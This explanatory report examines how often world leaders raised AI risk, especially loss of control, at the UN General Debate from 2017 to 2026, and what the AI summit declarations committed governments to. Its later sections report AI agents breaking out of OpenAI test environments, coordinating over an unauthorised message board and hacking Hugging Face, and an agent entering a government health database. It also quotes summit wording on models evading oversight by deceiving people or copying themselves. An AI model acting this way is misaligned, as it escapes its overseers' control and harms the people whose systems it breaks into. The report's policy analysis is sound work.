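# What heads of government have said about AI risk at the United Nations, and what their countries then did

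## The UN General Debate, the AI summits and how to test a speech against policy

Every September, nearly every country sends a president, prime minister, minister or ambassador to New York to address the United Nations General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat. The UN calls these speeches the General Debate. Speakers choose their own subjects, and they have spent much of their time on war, development, terrorism and climate change. Artificial intelligence became a common subject only recently. Khalilur Rahman, the Assembly's president in 2026, counted 128 delegations that raised it that year, up from five in 2022, according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026).

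Some of those speakers warned that people could lose control of AI systems. Since 2023 leaders have given similar warnings at a separate series of AI summits. Budgets, treaties and laws show what their governments did next, which does not always match what the leaders said.

### Who speaks, and in what order

Speakers in the General Debate do not answer one another, and officials usually write the speeches in advance, often in the capital, before anyone has heard the others, according to the United Nations' *Discussion Phase*, a guide to conference procedure. A delegation that objects to another's speech can use its right of reply, normally at the end of the day. The UN asks speakers to stay under fifteen minutes. A red light flashes when the time is up, but nobody cuts them off and many run over, according to Dickinson's *What to expect at the United Nations general debate* (2024). Each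 year's debate has a theme, which speakers may ignore. In 2026 it was "Restoring Trust, Managing Transformation", according to UNRIC's *Key facts to know about UN General Assembly* (2026).

Brazil's representative speaks first. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov, 2017) dates the custom to 1947, and UN officials say it began because nobody else wanted to open in the early years. The United States speaks second, as host of the UN headquarters. UN staff schedule the other speakers by rank, regional balance, the delegation's preference and the date of its request. In 2024, 134 governments wanted to speak on the opening day, so staff also had to go by who had asked first, according to the United Nations (2024).

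Speaking order depends heavily on rank. In the 2025 order on the United Nations' *General Debate* site, 32 presidents and monarchs come before the first prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba of Japan. A French president will therefore normally speak well before a British prime minister, and the gap is not evidence of which of them takes a subject more seriously.

Many countries send neither a president nor a prime minister. Baturo and colleagues found that, on average, heads of state or government gave about 39% of the speeches, vice-presidents, deputy prime ministers and foreign ministers about 54%, and ambassadors to the UN 7%. (For 1994 to 2014, the years with good records of each speaker's post, they put the leaders' share at 44.3%.) Recent debates have drawn far more leaders. In 2025 the speakers from 189 member states included 83 heads of state, 41 heads of government and 45 ministers, according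 to the United Nations' *General Assembly Concludes General Debate with Calls for Accountability, Inclusion*, so about 66% were leaders. In 2026 there were 113 leaders among 194 delegations, or 58%, according to China Daily's *UN General Assembly concludes General Debate* (2026). So if more presidents and prime ministers now talk about AI at the UN, one reason is that more of them speak in the debate.

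The head of government does not always give the speech. In 2025 the foreign minister, Anita Anand, spoke for Canada, and the ambassador spoke for Denmark. Such a speech still states the government's position, but it is weaker evidence of what the prime minister personally cares about.

### What the speeches commit a government to

Speeches in the General Debate don't commit a government to anything. The General Assembly adopts resolutions by voting, and aid donors and voting blocs press governments over how they vote. The speeches have no such link to any UN decision, as Baturo and colleagues point out, and this has both advantages and drawbacks.

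Speeches in the General Debate are informative because a government can talk about whatever it likes. A spokesperson for Germany's UN mission told researchers that the speeches are "the most sovereign thing that a country does" as a UN member. Small states use this freedom to say things that would harm them elsewhere. In 2014 the representative of Antigua and Barbuda used part of the country's speech to complain that the United States had not complied with a World Trade Organization ruling in the islands' favour.

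Leaders can also give these speeches without acting on them, because nobody at the UN checks afterwards whether a speaker's government did anything. Baerbock (2025), in *PGA Remarks at the Closing of the General Debate*, urged delegations to take the week's discussions home to their capitals and parliaments, but as President of the General Assembly she could not require it. Speakers also have voters at home in mind, and they present their countries as they would like others to see them. A leader who warns about AI in New York may want a treaty or may want to look farsighted to those voters, and the wording alone rarely shows which.

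The text of a leader's speech is at least easy to check. Baturo and colleagues built the UN General Debate Corpus, a searchable text collection of the speeches. Their first version held 7,314 speeches from 1970 to 2014. For the years before 1992, they had to convert poor scans of typewritten pages. *Words to unite nations* (2024) extended the corpus to cover 1946 to the present, with over 10,000 speeches from 202 countries, some of which no longer exist. The University of Birmingham's *United Nations General Debate Corpus* site lets anyone search the transcripts by country, topic, word or year.

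All the texts in the corpus are in English, using the UN's official translations for speeches given in other languages, so whether a French or Chinese speech contains the words "loss of control" depends partly on the translator. Delegations sometimes hand out a longer text than the speaker has time to read, or one with passages the speaker means to leave out, so quotations should come from the speech as delivered. The average speech in the first version of the corpus had 123 sentences, so a single sentence about AI is less than 1% of a speech that long. A search for the word would find both that sentence and a five-paragraph passage, but the single sentence is a much weaker signal.

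### The AI summits

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, where governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promises about how they would manage the dangers of their most capable models. France hosted the third, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. India hosted the fourth, the first in the Global South, in New Delhi in February 2026. It lasted five days, according to Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

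The next AI summit is due in Geneva in 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, treat the summits as a distinct forum for cooperation on AI, with early achievements. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in a paper of the same title, are more worried. They write that each host still sets the agenda and that the secretariat is improvised, and they think this limits the summits' effect on policy.

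Unlike the General Debate, an AI summit usually ends with a text that governments can endorse or refuse. This makes it easier to compare what a leader said with what their government did, since the speech and the signature may come in the same week. But diplomats negotiate most of the text beforehand, so a signature is seldom a response to a speech given at the summit.

### What loss of control means

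More than 100 independent experts wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that the governments at Bletchley set in motion. It describes loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". This means that people have tried to correct or stop the system and cannot, or have no way to try. A chatbot that gives bad advice does not meet this definition, because its maker can correct it or take it offline.

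*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds two routes to this outcome that are less dramatic than a machine revolt. People might deliberately release a highly independent system, or AI systems might gradually gain so much economic, cultural and governmental influence that nobody can take it back. Assessments of how near the danger is have also shifted. The safety report, whose evidence ended in December 2025, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose the risk but were improving in relevant areas. The Singapore text, from August 2026, cites early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems are an imminent concern.

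Leaders talk about many other dangers of AI, often in the same paragraph. The sentences in this table are invented examples of how a leader might describe each danger in a speech.

| Danger | What goes wrong | What a speaker might say (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them | "We may build machines that we cannot switch off." |
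| Misuse | A person deliberately uses AI to do harm | "A terrorist may soon ask a computer how to make a virus." |
| Job loss | AI takes over work that employers used to pay people to do | "Our call centres employ 200,000 people, and they are afraid." |
| Disinformation | People use AI to make or spread false content | "Fake videos of both candidates filled our screens before the vote." |
| Autonomous weapons | Armed forces let a weapon choose and attack targets without a human decision | "No drone should decide whom to kill." |

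Some of these categories overlap. The safety report classifies manipulation as malicious use, so disinformation is a kind of misuse, but it has its own row because a speaker can easily raise forged videos without mentioning cyberattacks or viruses. An autonomous weapon that works as its makers intended may be an outrage, but it counts as loss of control only if its commanders cannot call it back.

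"Control" is the easiest word to misread. If a president says after a passage about drones that AI must stay under human control, that probably means a person should approve each strike. In a speech about the power of technology companies, it may be a complaint about who owns AI. Rahman's closing remarks in 2026 raised control in roughly that sense, with a warning against leaving the technology to a handful of countries and companies. Only the surrounding sentences can show whether the speaker fears systems that people cannot stop. "Systemic risk" also has more than one meaning. The safety report uses it for harms that come from the wide spread of AI, such as effects on jobs, whereas in the EU's AI Act it refers to general-purpose models that could cause harm on a large scale.

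### Testing a speech against policy

Four questions do most of the work, and the answers need dates.

The exact words of a speech matter, and so do its date, its place and the speaker's office. A prime minister at the General Assembly, a science minister at a summit and an ambassador reading a prepared text all speak for their governments, but their words carry different weight.

A government can follow a speech on AI risk with four kinds of action. It can fund safety work, meaning research into AI risks or the testing of AI models, but not subsidies for data centres. It can sign a text on AI, though most of these are declarations, which create no legal duty, so a signature counts for less than binding law. It can adopt binding law, meaning a statute, a regulation or a ratified treaty that courts or regulators can enforce. It can also create a new public body, such as an AI safety institute,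 which tests advanced models and researches their risks.

Any of these may also fail to address the danger the speaker described. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the remit of South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A leader who warned about uncontrollable machines and then founded an office to study cyberattacks has acted on AI risk, but not quite on the risk in the speech.

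**Was the initiative already planned?** The UN's guide lists giving advance notice of an initiative as one use of a General Debate speech. When a leader announces a new institute, ministers may have approved it months earlier.

**Did the policy last?** A new government can cut budgets, repeal orders and rename institutes. A law that still binds companies three years later is stronger evidence that a government acted on a speech than a fund that the next cabinet cancelled soon after taking office.

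The third question is the hardest to answer, as an invented example shows. In September 2024 the prime minister of Veldania, a fictional country, tells the General Assembly that humanity could lose control of AI. In March 2025 Veldania's parliament creates an AI safety institute with a budget of €20 million. The prime minister seems to have made a promise and kept it.

Now suppose that the science ministry had published its plan for the institute in February 2024, with the same €20 million, and that the speechwriters took their paragraph from the ministry's briefing. In that case the plan led to the speech. Or suppose that an AI-assisted attack had shut down three hospitals in 2023, and frightened voters pushed the prime minister to speak and parliament to act. The institute would then have opened even without the speech. Or suppose that the country and its neighbour Lorvia belong to a regional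 union that requires such an institute. Lorvia opens one the same month, although its prime minister's UN speech was entirely about fishing rights. In all three cases the institute opened after the speech but not because of it.

In 2012 President Obama used the General Debate to attack Iran's government over its nuclear programme. A year later his tone was conciliatory, and an interim deal followed. The public learned afterwards that American and Iranian officials had been holding secret talks. Baturo and colleagues use the case to show that governments choose their words strategically. It also shows that a change of tone can follow a policy change that outsiders cannot yet see.

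A change in the plan itself would be better evidence. If Veldania's cabinet had tripled the institute's budget in the month after the speech and cited the promise made in New York in its minutes, the case for cause and effect would be fairly good. Governments seldom publish such minutes, so researchers often have to compare countries instead. Suppose six of ten countries whose leaders gave strong warnings then set up an AI body. If six of ten countries with silent leaders did so too, the warnings would not help to predict policy. If only two of the silent ten did, strong speeches would help to predict policy, though a shared cause such as the hospital attack could still explain both the speeches and the policy.

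Baturo and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on another subject. The United States had pressed governments to sign agreements not to hand over its citizens to the International Criminal Court. The researchers turned the vocabulary of General Debate speeches into numerical scores and added them to an existing statistical model of which countries signed. One score helped predict signing, as governments that talked more about security and terrorism were more likely to sign. The researchers said the link needed further analysis, and nothing in it suggests that the speeches caused the signatures. It is more likely that worry about terrorism led governments both to talk about it and to sign.

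The opposite mistake is to dismiss every speech that no law followed as empty. The government may have fallen before its bill reached a vote, or the country may already have had a law in force when its leader spoke. A ministry can find money within a few months, but a statute may take years, so a count that stops one year after the speech will miss most laws.

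## How often leaders mentioned AI, and when loss of control appeared, 2017 to 2026

Three speakers mentioned artificial intelligence in the 2017 General Debate, and 128 delegations did in 2026. Nobody kept a single count throughout the period. Reporters, UN officials and a foundation that trains diplomats each counted mentions in some of the years, using their own methods, so mentions clearly rose, but the exact pattern is uncertain. The fear that people could lose control of AI is hard to find in the debate before 2023, and even that year few of the speakers who discussed AI raised it.

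### The count, year by year

The figure of three for 2017 comes from the Associated Press. António Guterres recalled in 2023 that only two other leaders had used the term in 2017, his first year as UN Secretary-General. The two accounts match if the agency's three speakers include Guterres.

There is no published total for 2018, but at least eleven countries named AI in their speeches: Belgium, France, Malta, Mexico, Namibia, Pakistan, Serbia, Singapore, Suriname, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Their remarks about it varied widely. Emmanuel Macron wanted countries to jointly set rules that would reconcile AI with their ethics, Namibia's speaker hoped for jobs for young people, and Serbia's listed AI among the things young Serbs were good at. Suriname's speaker rejected research on AI for warfare.

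Much of the record for later years comes from Digital Watch, an observatory that the foundation Diplo runs for diplomats. Digital Watch counted speeches on any digital subject, from internet access to cybercrime, and found 47 in 2017, 63 in 2018 and 84 in 2019 (*Digital policy on the agenda of the UN General Assembly’s 74th session*, 2019). In 2020, when leaders sent recorded speeches because of the pandemic, the number fell to 76 out of 176 (*Digital on the agenda of the the UN General Assembly’s 75th session*, 2020).

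Neither review gives a separate total for AI, only examples. In 2019 Slovenia's speaker quoted an estimate that AI would do as much as 80% of future work. In 2020 the Czech Republic, Romania, Slovenia, Spain and the Holy See mentioned it. Digital Watch's *76th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 76)* (2021) names six countries: Austria, Colombia, the Czech Republic, Latvia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The true numbers for these years are probably higher.

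Few delegations mentioned AI in 2022. Khalilur Rahman puts the number at five, and Digital Watch's *Predictions ahead of UNGA 78* (2023) likewise refers to "only a few countries", such as the Philippines and Rwanda. That year, 91 countries and the European Union talked about digital matters of some kind.

OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the 2022 debate, and in September 2023 AI featured in 39 speeches, according to Digital Watch's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* (2023). The Associated Press put the number at "more than 20". Both credited ChatGPT with the rise. The number of speakers on digital themes rose only from 92 to 94, so speakers seem to have given AI some of the time they already spent on technology.

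By a rough count, at least around 40 delegations mentioned AI at the General Assembly in 2024. Digital Watch's *79th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 79)* (2024) names 30 under its AI heading, not counting Guterres, and about ten more elsewhere on the page in connection with AI. For 2025, the daily reports in Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)* connect 25 countries with AI in the first two days of the debate, ten on the first day and fifteen on the second. At that pace, the total would have been well over 40 by the end of the week, though ministers and ambassadors, who dominate the later days, may have had other priorities.

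| Year | Speakers who raised AI | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | Associated Press |
| 2018 | No total; at least 12, with Guterres | Tally of the speeches |
| 2019 | No total; at least 3 | Digital Watch for Guterres and Slovenia, plus Boris Johnson's speech |
| 2020 | No total; at least 5 | Digital Watch |
| 2021 | No total; at least 6 | Digital Watch |
| 2022 | 5 | Rahman, in Global Issues |
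| 2023 | 39, or "more than 20" | Digital Watch and Associated Press |
| 2024 | No total; at least about 40 | Tally from Digital Watch |
| 2025 | No total; at least 25 countries in two days | Tally from Digital Watch |
| 2026 | 128 of 194 | Rahman, in Global Issues |

A researcher could fill the gaps by running the same search on every year in the University of Birmingham archive. Unlike the table, the resulting series would use one method throughout.

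### Why the counts differ

The two figures for 2023 differ by almost half, which may be partly due to timing. The Associated Press story places the main events in New York "last week", but the debate ended on Tuesday, 26 September. The speakers for the Holy See, Nicaragua and Canada all mentioned AI on that last day, so a count that stopped at the weekend would have missed them.

The agency's "more than 20" is also cautious. The agency names five countries (Argentina, East Timor, Lesotho, Namibia and North Macedonia) that are not among the 25 speakers sorted below, which brings the total to at least 30. A count of 39 is therefore believable.

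The count also depends on who is included. In 2025 the 194 speakers were 189 member states, three observers (Palestine, the Holy See and the EU), Guterres and the Assembly's president, according to Global Issues' *‘Hot debates about hot topics’, a strength not a weakness* (2025). Rahman also gave 194 as the total for 2026, perhaps on the same basis. Leaving out observers and UN officials would lower a count by at most five, a small change to a total of 128 but a large one to a total of three or five.

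Search terms can cause bigger differences. A search for "artificial intelligence" misses a speech that mentions only algorithms or new technologies, but a human reader might count it. According to Digital Watch's *78th Session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 78)*, Diplo used software to draft its reports for 2023, and its experts then corrected them. Rahman did not say how the UN reached its figures.

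A count also gives the same weight to Canada's ambassador, who in 2023 mentioned AI once in a list of things that worried Canadians, as to Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, who spent most of his speech on it.

This affects Rahman's comparison of 2022 and 2026. The number of delegations rose from five to 128, or more than 25 times. But at least eleven countries had raised AI in 2018, and 128 is less than twelve times that. Either attention dipped while the war in Ukraine and the pandemic filled the speeches, or the UN applied a stricter test to 2022 than a person reading the 2018 speeches would. In both cases, starting from 2022 makes the growth look larger. The increase since 2023 is more reliable. By Diplo's count it was a little over three times, and most of it came after 2024.

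### Talk of control before 2023

In his 2017 speech, Guterres said AI could speed up development but might also upset labour markets, global security and the fabric of societies. Those are effects of people using AI, and he did not warn that people might lose control of the systems.

The following year Guterres said much more about technology, and he came closest to loss of control when he spoke about weapons. He told the Assembly that the prospect of machines with the discretion to kill was "morally repugnant". In 2021 Austria's speaker took the same position and called for a ban on killer robots, systems in which an algorithm decides in a split second who lives and who dies. Such weapons are not a case of loss of control as long as they obey their commanders.

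Other early remarks were vaguer or less serious. In 2018 Estonia's speaker hoped that good international law would help humanity avoid "Armageddon scenarios" from new technologies, but did not say what those scenarios were. In 2019 Boris Johnson asked, at least half jokingly, whether AI would bring helpful robots or Terminators. A search of the Birmingham transcripts might find a serious warning from before 2023, but it would be an isolated one.

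In May 2023, hundreds of technology leaders and scientists, including the head of OpenAI, signed a statement about "the risk of extinction from AI". The Associated Press wrote that the statement had made the idea of a runaway-robot disaster sound much less far-fetched. By the debate in New York that September, leaders could mention such a disaster without seeming eccentric.

### Sorting the 2023 speeches

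On 19 September 2023 Guterres told the Assembly that generative AI, which produces text and images, might lead humanity "across a Rubicon and into more danger than we can control". He then described harms already under way: a widening digital divide, hate speech and disinformation that AI amplifies, and surveillance that violates human rights on a mass scale. He also promised an advisory body on AI.

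It is unclear whether that sentence warns about loss of control. It mentions control, but it says people cannot control the danger, and the dangers that follow are things people do with AI. Many of the speeches are similarly hard to classify, so it helps to sort them by a fixed rule. The sample is 25 speeches, by Guterres, the Holy See and 23 member states.

A speech goes into every category it fits. Loss of control and misuse keep their earlier meanings, but misuse here also includes surveillance and autonomous weapons, because somebody chooses to deploy them. The inequality and jobs category covers lost work, unequal access, discrimination and the concentration of AI in a few hands. A speech counts under benefits if the speaker says that AI can do good, even in a phrase such as "enormous potential", but not if the speaker only says that AI should serve humanity.

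Prince Albert II of Monaco's speech is classified under misuse and benefits, not loss of control. He listed AI among the "existential threats" facing the world, but his examples were all misuse: cyberattacks with AI on hospitals and UN aid operations, and weapons that might decide questions of life and death. He also saw immense potential in AI for the UN's development goals, which counts as a benefit.

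| Category | Speeches out of 25 | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 2 | Israel, United Kingdom |
| Misuse | 14 | Barbados, Chile, Costa Rica, Guterres, Holy See, Iceland, Israel, Monaco, Nepal, Nicaragua, Singapore, United Kingdom, United States, Venezuela |
| Inequality and jobs | 9 | Chile, Guterres, Holy See, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Nicaragua, Singapore, Venezuela |
| Benefits | 14 | Chile, Guterres, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Malta, Monaco, Nicaragua, Singapore, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States |
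| None of these | 5 | Canada, China, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Korea |

The two clear warnings came on 22 September, from Benjamin Netanyahu and Oliver Dowden. Malta's prime minister also spoke that day of machines taking over, but only to dismiss the idea as a media scare, so the speech does not count as a warning.

Three speeches, including Guterres's, came close to describing loss of control. President Biden said that people must govern AI and not let it govern them, which could be a warning or only a turn of phrase. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, quoted Guterres's Rubicon line and applied it to war, arguing that AI-enabled weapons would leave leaders so little time to decide that countries could stumble into conflicts nobody wanted. This is closer to loss of control than the other passages about weapons because the harm would be unintended. But Balakrishnan was describing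 haste, and the machines in the example do what their designers built them to do. Counting all three would bring the total for loss of control to five speeches, still far fewer than for misuse.

Iceland's foreign minister, Thórdís Kolbrún Reykfjörd Gylfadóttir, was more typical. She feared AI would become "a tool of destruction" and objected to propaganda bots, saying that freedom of expression belongs to human beings. President Gabriel Boric of Chile told the Assembly about a mother who went to the police because boys at school had used AI to make pornographic pictures of her daughter. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, was among the few who concentrated on jobs.

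Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, wanted rules that would keep people safe without holding back research and the economy. She then discussed disinformation but did not clearly link it to AI. A more generous reading would also count Slovenia under misuse, bringing that total to fifteen.

Of the five speeches that fit no category, the AI passages in China's and South Korea's were about who should make the rules. Somalia's prime minister spoke of "new and terrifying threats" from AI without saying what they were.

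UN Geneva's summary of the week, *General Debate ends with UN focused on challenges ahead* (2023), similarly mentions AI as a problem of misuse, in the same sentence that calls climate change an existential threat. UN staff also used AI software to analyze the speeches of 178 leaders and ministers, whose main concerns were climate, development and peace, according to UN Geneva's *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* (2023). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, had said from the podium that the climate crisis was taking up the attention that AI needed.

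### Existential language in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 Guterres named two existential threats, the climate crisis and the rapid advance of technology, in particular AI. He talked about a few companies dominating AI without oversight and a split into rival internets and economies. Like Monaco's the year before, his reasons had little to do with machines escaping control.

Two other leaders went further. Boric reminded the Assembly of the first law of robotics, a rule from Isaac Asimov's science fiction that a robot may not harm humans or let them come to harm. That rule addresses a worry about the robot's own behaviour. Muhammad Yunus, who then led Bangladesh's interim government, raised the existential risk of "autonomous intelligence". They were two of about forty speakers who discussed AI, or three if Guterres is counted.

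Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the Greek prime minister, warned that year that AI could become a "weapon of control in an uncertain world order". He meant that some people would use it to dominate others, not that people would lose control of it. Just Security, an American online journal of law and policy, listed this remark under the existential threats of AI, together with worries about elections and disinformation. Counting warnings about loss of control by the headings in such reviews would therefore give too high a number.

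Speakers said even less about losing control of AI in 2025. Guterres said that technology must be "our servant, not our master". Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, named uncontrolled AI among the problems no country could solve alone. She listed it alongside carbon emissions, so "uncontrolled" most likely meant unregulated. Costa Rica's speaker named AI governance as one of three great challenges, with nuclear weapons and the environmental crisis, and demanded a treaty to keep weapons under meaningful human control. Ukraine's speaker said rules for AI in weapons were as urgent as stopping the spread of nuclear arms.

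The 2025 evidence is thin, however. Diplo's software wrote the daily summaries from recordings, and Digital Watch warns that they may contain errors. A summary can easily omit a single sentence about loss of control, and a leader may have plainly warned of it later that week. It is therefore fairer to say that there was little sign of such warnings than that there were none.

### The 2026 debate

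In 2026 more delegations raised AI than climate change or human rights, according to Rahman, and China Daily reported that the subject had moved from the margins of the debate to its centre. Peace still came first in Rahman's closing summary, ahead of stalled development and inequality. The Assembly's president said the speakers on AI were hopeful about its potential but had many questions about who designs it, who benefits and who bears the risk. Rahman picked out the line "No machine possesses democratic legitimacy."

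A few days before the session opened, Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an overview by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. "Runaway" is much plainer than the Rubicon line of 2023 and describes the AI systems themselves.

On the opening day Guterres put it more mildly, saying the danger was technology without accountability. He asked for an international framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and urged the leading AI countries to talk to each other more. Other leaders also called for safeguards that day, while some stressed the need to leave room for innovation, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Associated Press' *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super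 intelligence'?* (2026) described two rival visions in the hall that might have come out of comic books.

AI became a major subject of the week after incidents in which systems had slipped out of human control and after warnings by company insiders, according to Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026). Just as the session opened, the UN's scientific panel on AI described the most serious case, which dated from July. A group of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of the environments in which OpenAI was testing them, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 23 September, the second day of the debate, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

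The heads of major AI firms added to the pressure that week by asking the UN to set controls on the technology they were building, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). In 2023 national leaders could cite the extinction statement, and by 2026 they could also cite actual break-outs. The Security Council met to discuss the risks of frontier AI during the debate.

Rahman's figure does not show how many of the 128 warned that people could lose control of AI. Rahman listed "control" as one of the themes, but the word is as ambiguous here as elsewhere. At the 2023 proportions, about ten delegations would have given a clear warning, and the incidents make a higher number likely. Finding the actual number would require sorting all 128 speeches, as was done for 2023.

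The July break-out may also be a shared cause of the speeches of 2026 and of any rules that governments adopted afterwards.

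## What governments signed: the AI summit declarations and the Council of Europe treaty

Governments endorsed one or more texts, all of them declarations, at each of the four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. The Seoul wording on loss of control was more exact than Bletchley's, but later declarations barely mentioned the subject. Meanwhile, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, finished a treaty on AI. The treaty will bind the countries that ratify it but is not yet in force.

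### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Few heads of government came to the first summit. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, hosted Giorgia Meloni of Italy and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The United States sent its vice-president, Kamala Harris, and China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology.

Every country represented at the AI Safety Summit endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the EU and 28 countries, including China, the United States, Brazil and Israel. New Zealand added its name in October 2024.

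The signatories wrote that frontier AI could bring substantial risks through deliberate misuse or through "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what people want it to pursue. The phrase covers loss of control, but also minor faults that engineers could fix within hours. The signatories also saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", so they had accidents in mind as well as misuse.

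The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to adopt policies suited to those risks, while noting that national approaches might differ. They set no budget or deadline, though they looked forward to meeting again in 2024.

On the second day a smaller group discussed how to test new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU, and ten companies and laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China, which had endorsed the declaration, was not in this group.

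### Seoul, May 2024

Sunak and President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea co-chaired the leaders' session in Seoul, which was held online, and ministers met in person the next day, China Daily reported. The two sessions produced separate texts, and the difference between them matters when comparing leaders' words with policy.

The leaders endorsed the Seoul Declaration and an annex on the science of AI safety. They represented the EU and the same ten countries that had joined the testing discussion at Bletchley. They treated safety as one of three related goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity, and noted that developers of frontier AI had a particular responsibility. They did not mention control or human oversight.

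The ministers were much more specific. In their statement, included in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". They said a model might do this by getting round its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval.

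"Capability" refers to what an AI system can do, and "propensity" to what it tends to do. By including both words, the ministers accepted that a system might tend to escape supervision without anyone having told it to. They also wrote of the need to prevent the "misalignment" of highly independent systems. Of all the texts from the four summits, this one comes closest to the safety report's definition of loss of control.

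Twenty-seven countries and the EU endorsed the ministers' statement. Brazil, China and Ireland, which had all endorsed the Bletchley text, did not endorse this one, while Mexico and New Zealand were new endorsers. The statement contains the plainest warning about loss of control in the summit series, but ministers endorsed it rather than presidents or prime ministers.

Seoul also produced two promises that outsiders could check. The ministers said they would work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Sixteen AI companies, including Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government announced that the companies would not develop or deploy a model if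 they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

### Paris, February 2025

Emmanuel Macron hosted the third summit and invited Narendra Modi to co-chair it, and together they shifted its focus to investment in AI and wider access to it. More than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries came to the Grand Palais. The day before the summit opened, Macron posted AI-generated videos of himself to publicise it, adding that AI could do "very big things" for healthcare and energy. At the summit he announced that private investors had pledged nearly €110 billion for AI in France, and he urged the EU to simplify its rules. He also launched Current AI, a foundation with a $400 million endowment, backed by nine governments, to support open data and tools. Modi argued for wider access to the technology, above all in the Global South.

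The Paris summit produced the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. A note at the top limits it to civil uses of AI (Digital Watch, *AI Action Summit*, 2025). The signatories wanted AI to be open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy. They also wrote about energy use, jobs, the digital divide and the danger that a few companies would dominate the market. On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised more work on AI's risks to reliable information. The Paris text omits Seoul's warning about systems that evade human oversight and Bletchley's reference to catastrophic harm.

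Fifty-eight countries, including China, France and India, signed the Paris summit declaration, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). Climate Action counted 61 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The higher figure may include governments that signed after the first list came out.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration. The British government said that the text did not go far enough on global governance or on AI's effects on national security. By contrast, US Vice President JD Vance used his speech at the summit to warn against excessive regulation. The British explanation should be read with some caution, because refusing spared the UK a public split with the United States.

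A country missing from the list did not necessarily refuse to sign. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye endorsed the Bletchley declaration and are not among the 58 signatories in Paris, but unlike the United States and the United Kingdom, they did not publicly refuse. The other 22 Bletchley countries signed.

Some people who worry about advanced AI were disappointed for a different reason. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

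### New Delhi, February 2026

Modi opened the leaders' part of the fourth summit on 19 February, and Macron and António Guterres also spoke. The summit drew more than 20 heads of state, some 60 ministers and delegations from over 100 countries. The Indian organisers arranged the programme under the headings People, Planet and Progress, and assigned safe and trusted AI to one of seven working groups.

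Much of the event was a trade fair and a public campaign. More than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries took part, and India set a Guinness World Record by collecting 250,946 pledges of responsible AI use in 24 hours. Heads of technology companies had their own round table with government leaders, and critics pointed out that trade unions and human rights groups had nothing comparable.

India published the New Delhi Declaration on 21 February with the support of 86 countries and two international organisations. This time the United States and the United Kingdom both endorsed it, as did China. The signatories called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and wider sharing of its benefits, and pointed to a set of voluntary projects. They treated security mainly as a way to earn public trust, and the declaration appears to contain nothing like the Seoul passage on AI evading human oversight.

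The language probably weakened more because of the hosts' aims than because more governments had to agree on it. Sunak called a summit about safety, whereas Macron wanted investment and Modi wanted access for poorer countries. By 2025 the American government had also turned against safety rules, which made a strong text harder to negotiate. The language did weaken as the number of countries grew, from 28 at Bletchley and 27 for the ministers' text in Seoul to 58 in Paris and 86 in New Delhi. But China and the United States both accepted a warning about control at Bletchley, so a broad group can agree on one.

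The change in wording is not evidence that the danger had receded. The scientists advising the same governments found that AI systems were improving in the abilities that loss of control would require. The New Delhi text predates the break-out from OpenAI's test environments in July 2026, so the 2027 summit in Geneva will be the first since that incident. President Guy Parmelin of Switzerland announced in New Delhi that his country would host it, and the United Arab Emirates is due to host the next one in 2028.

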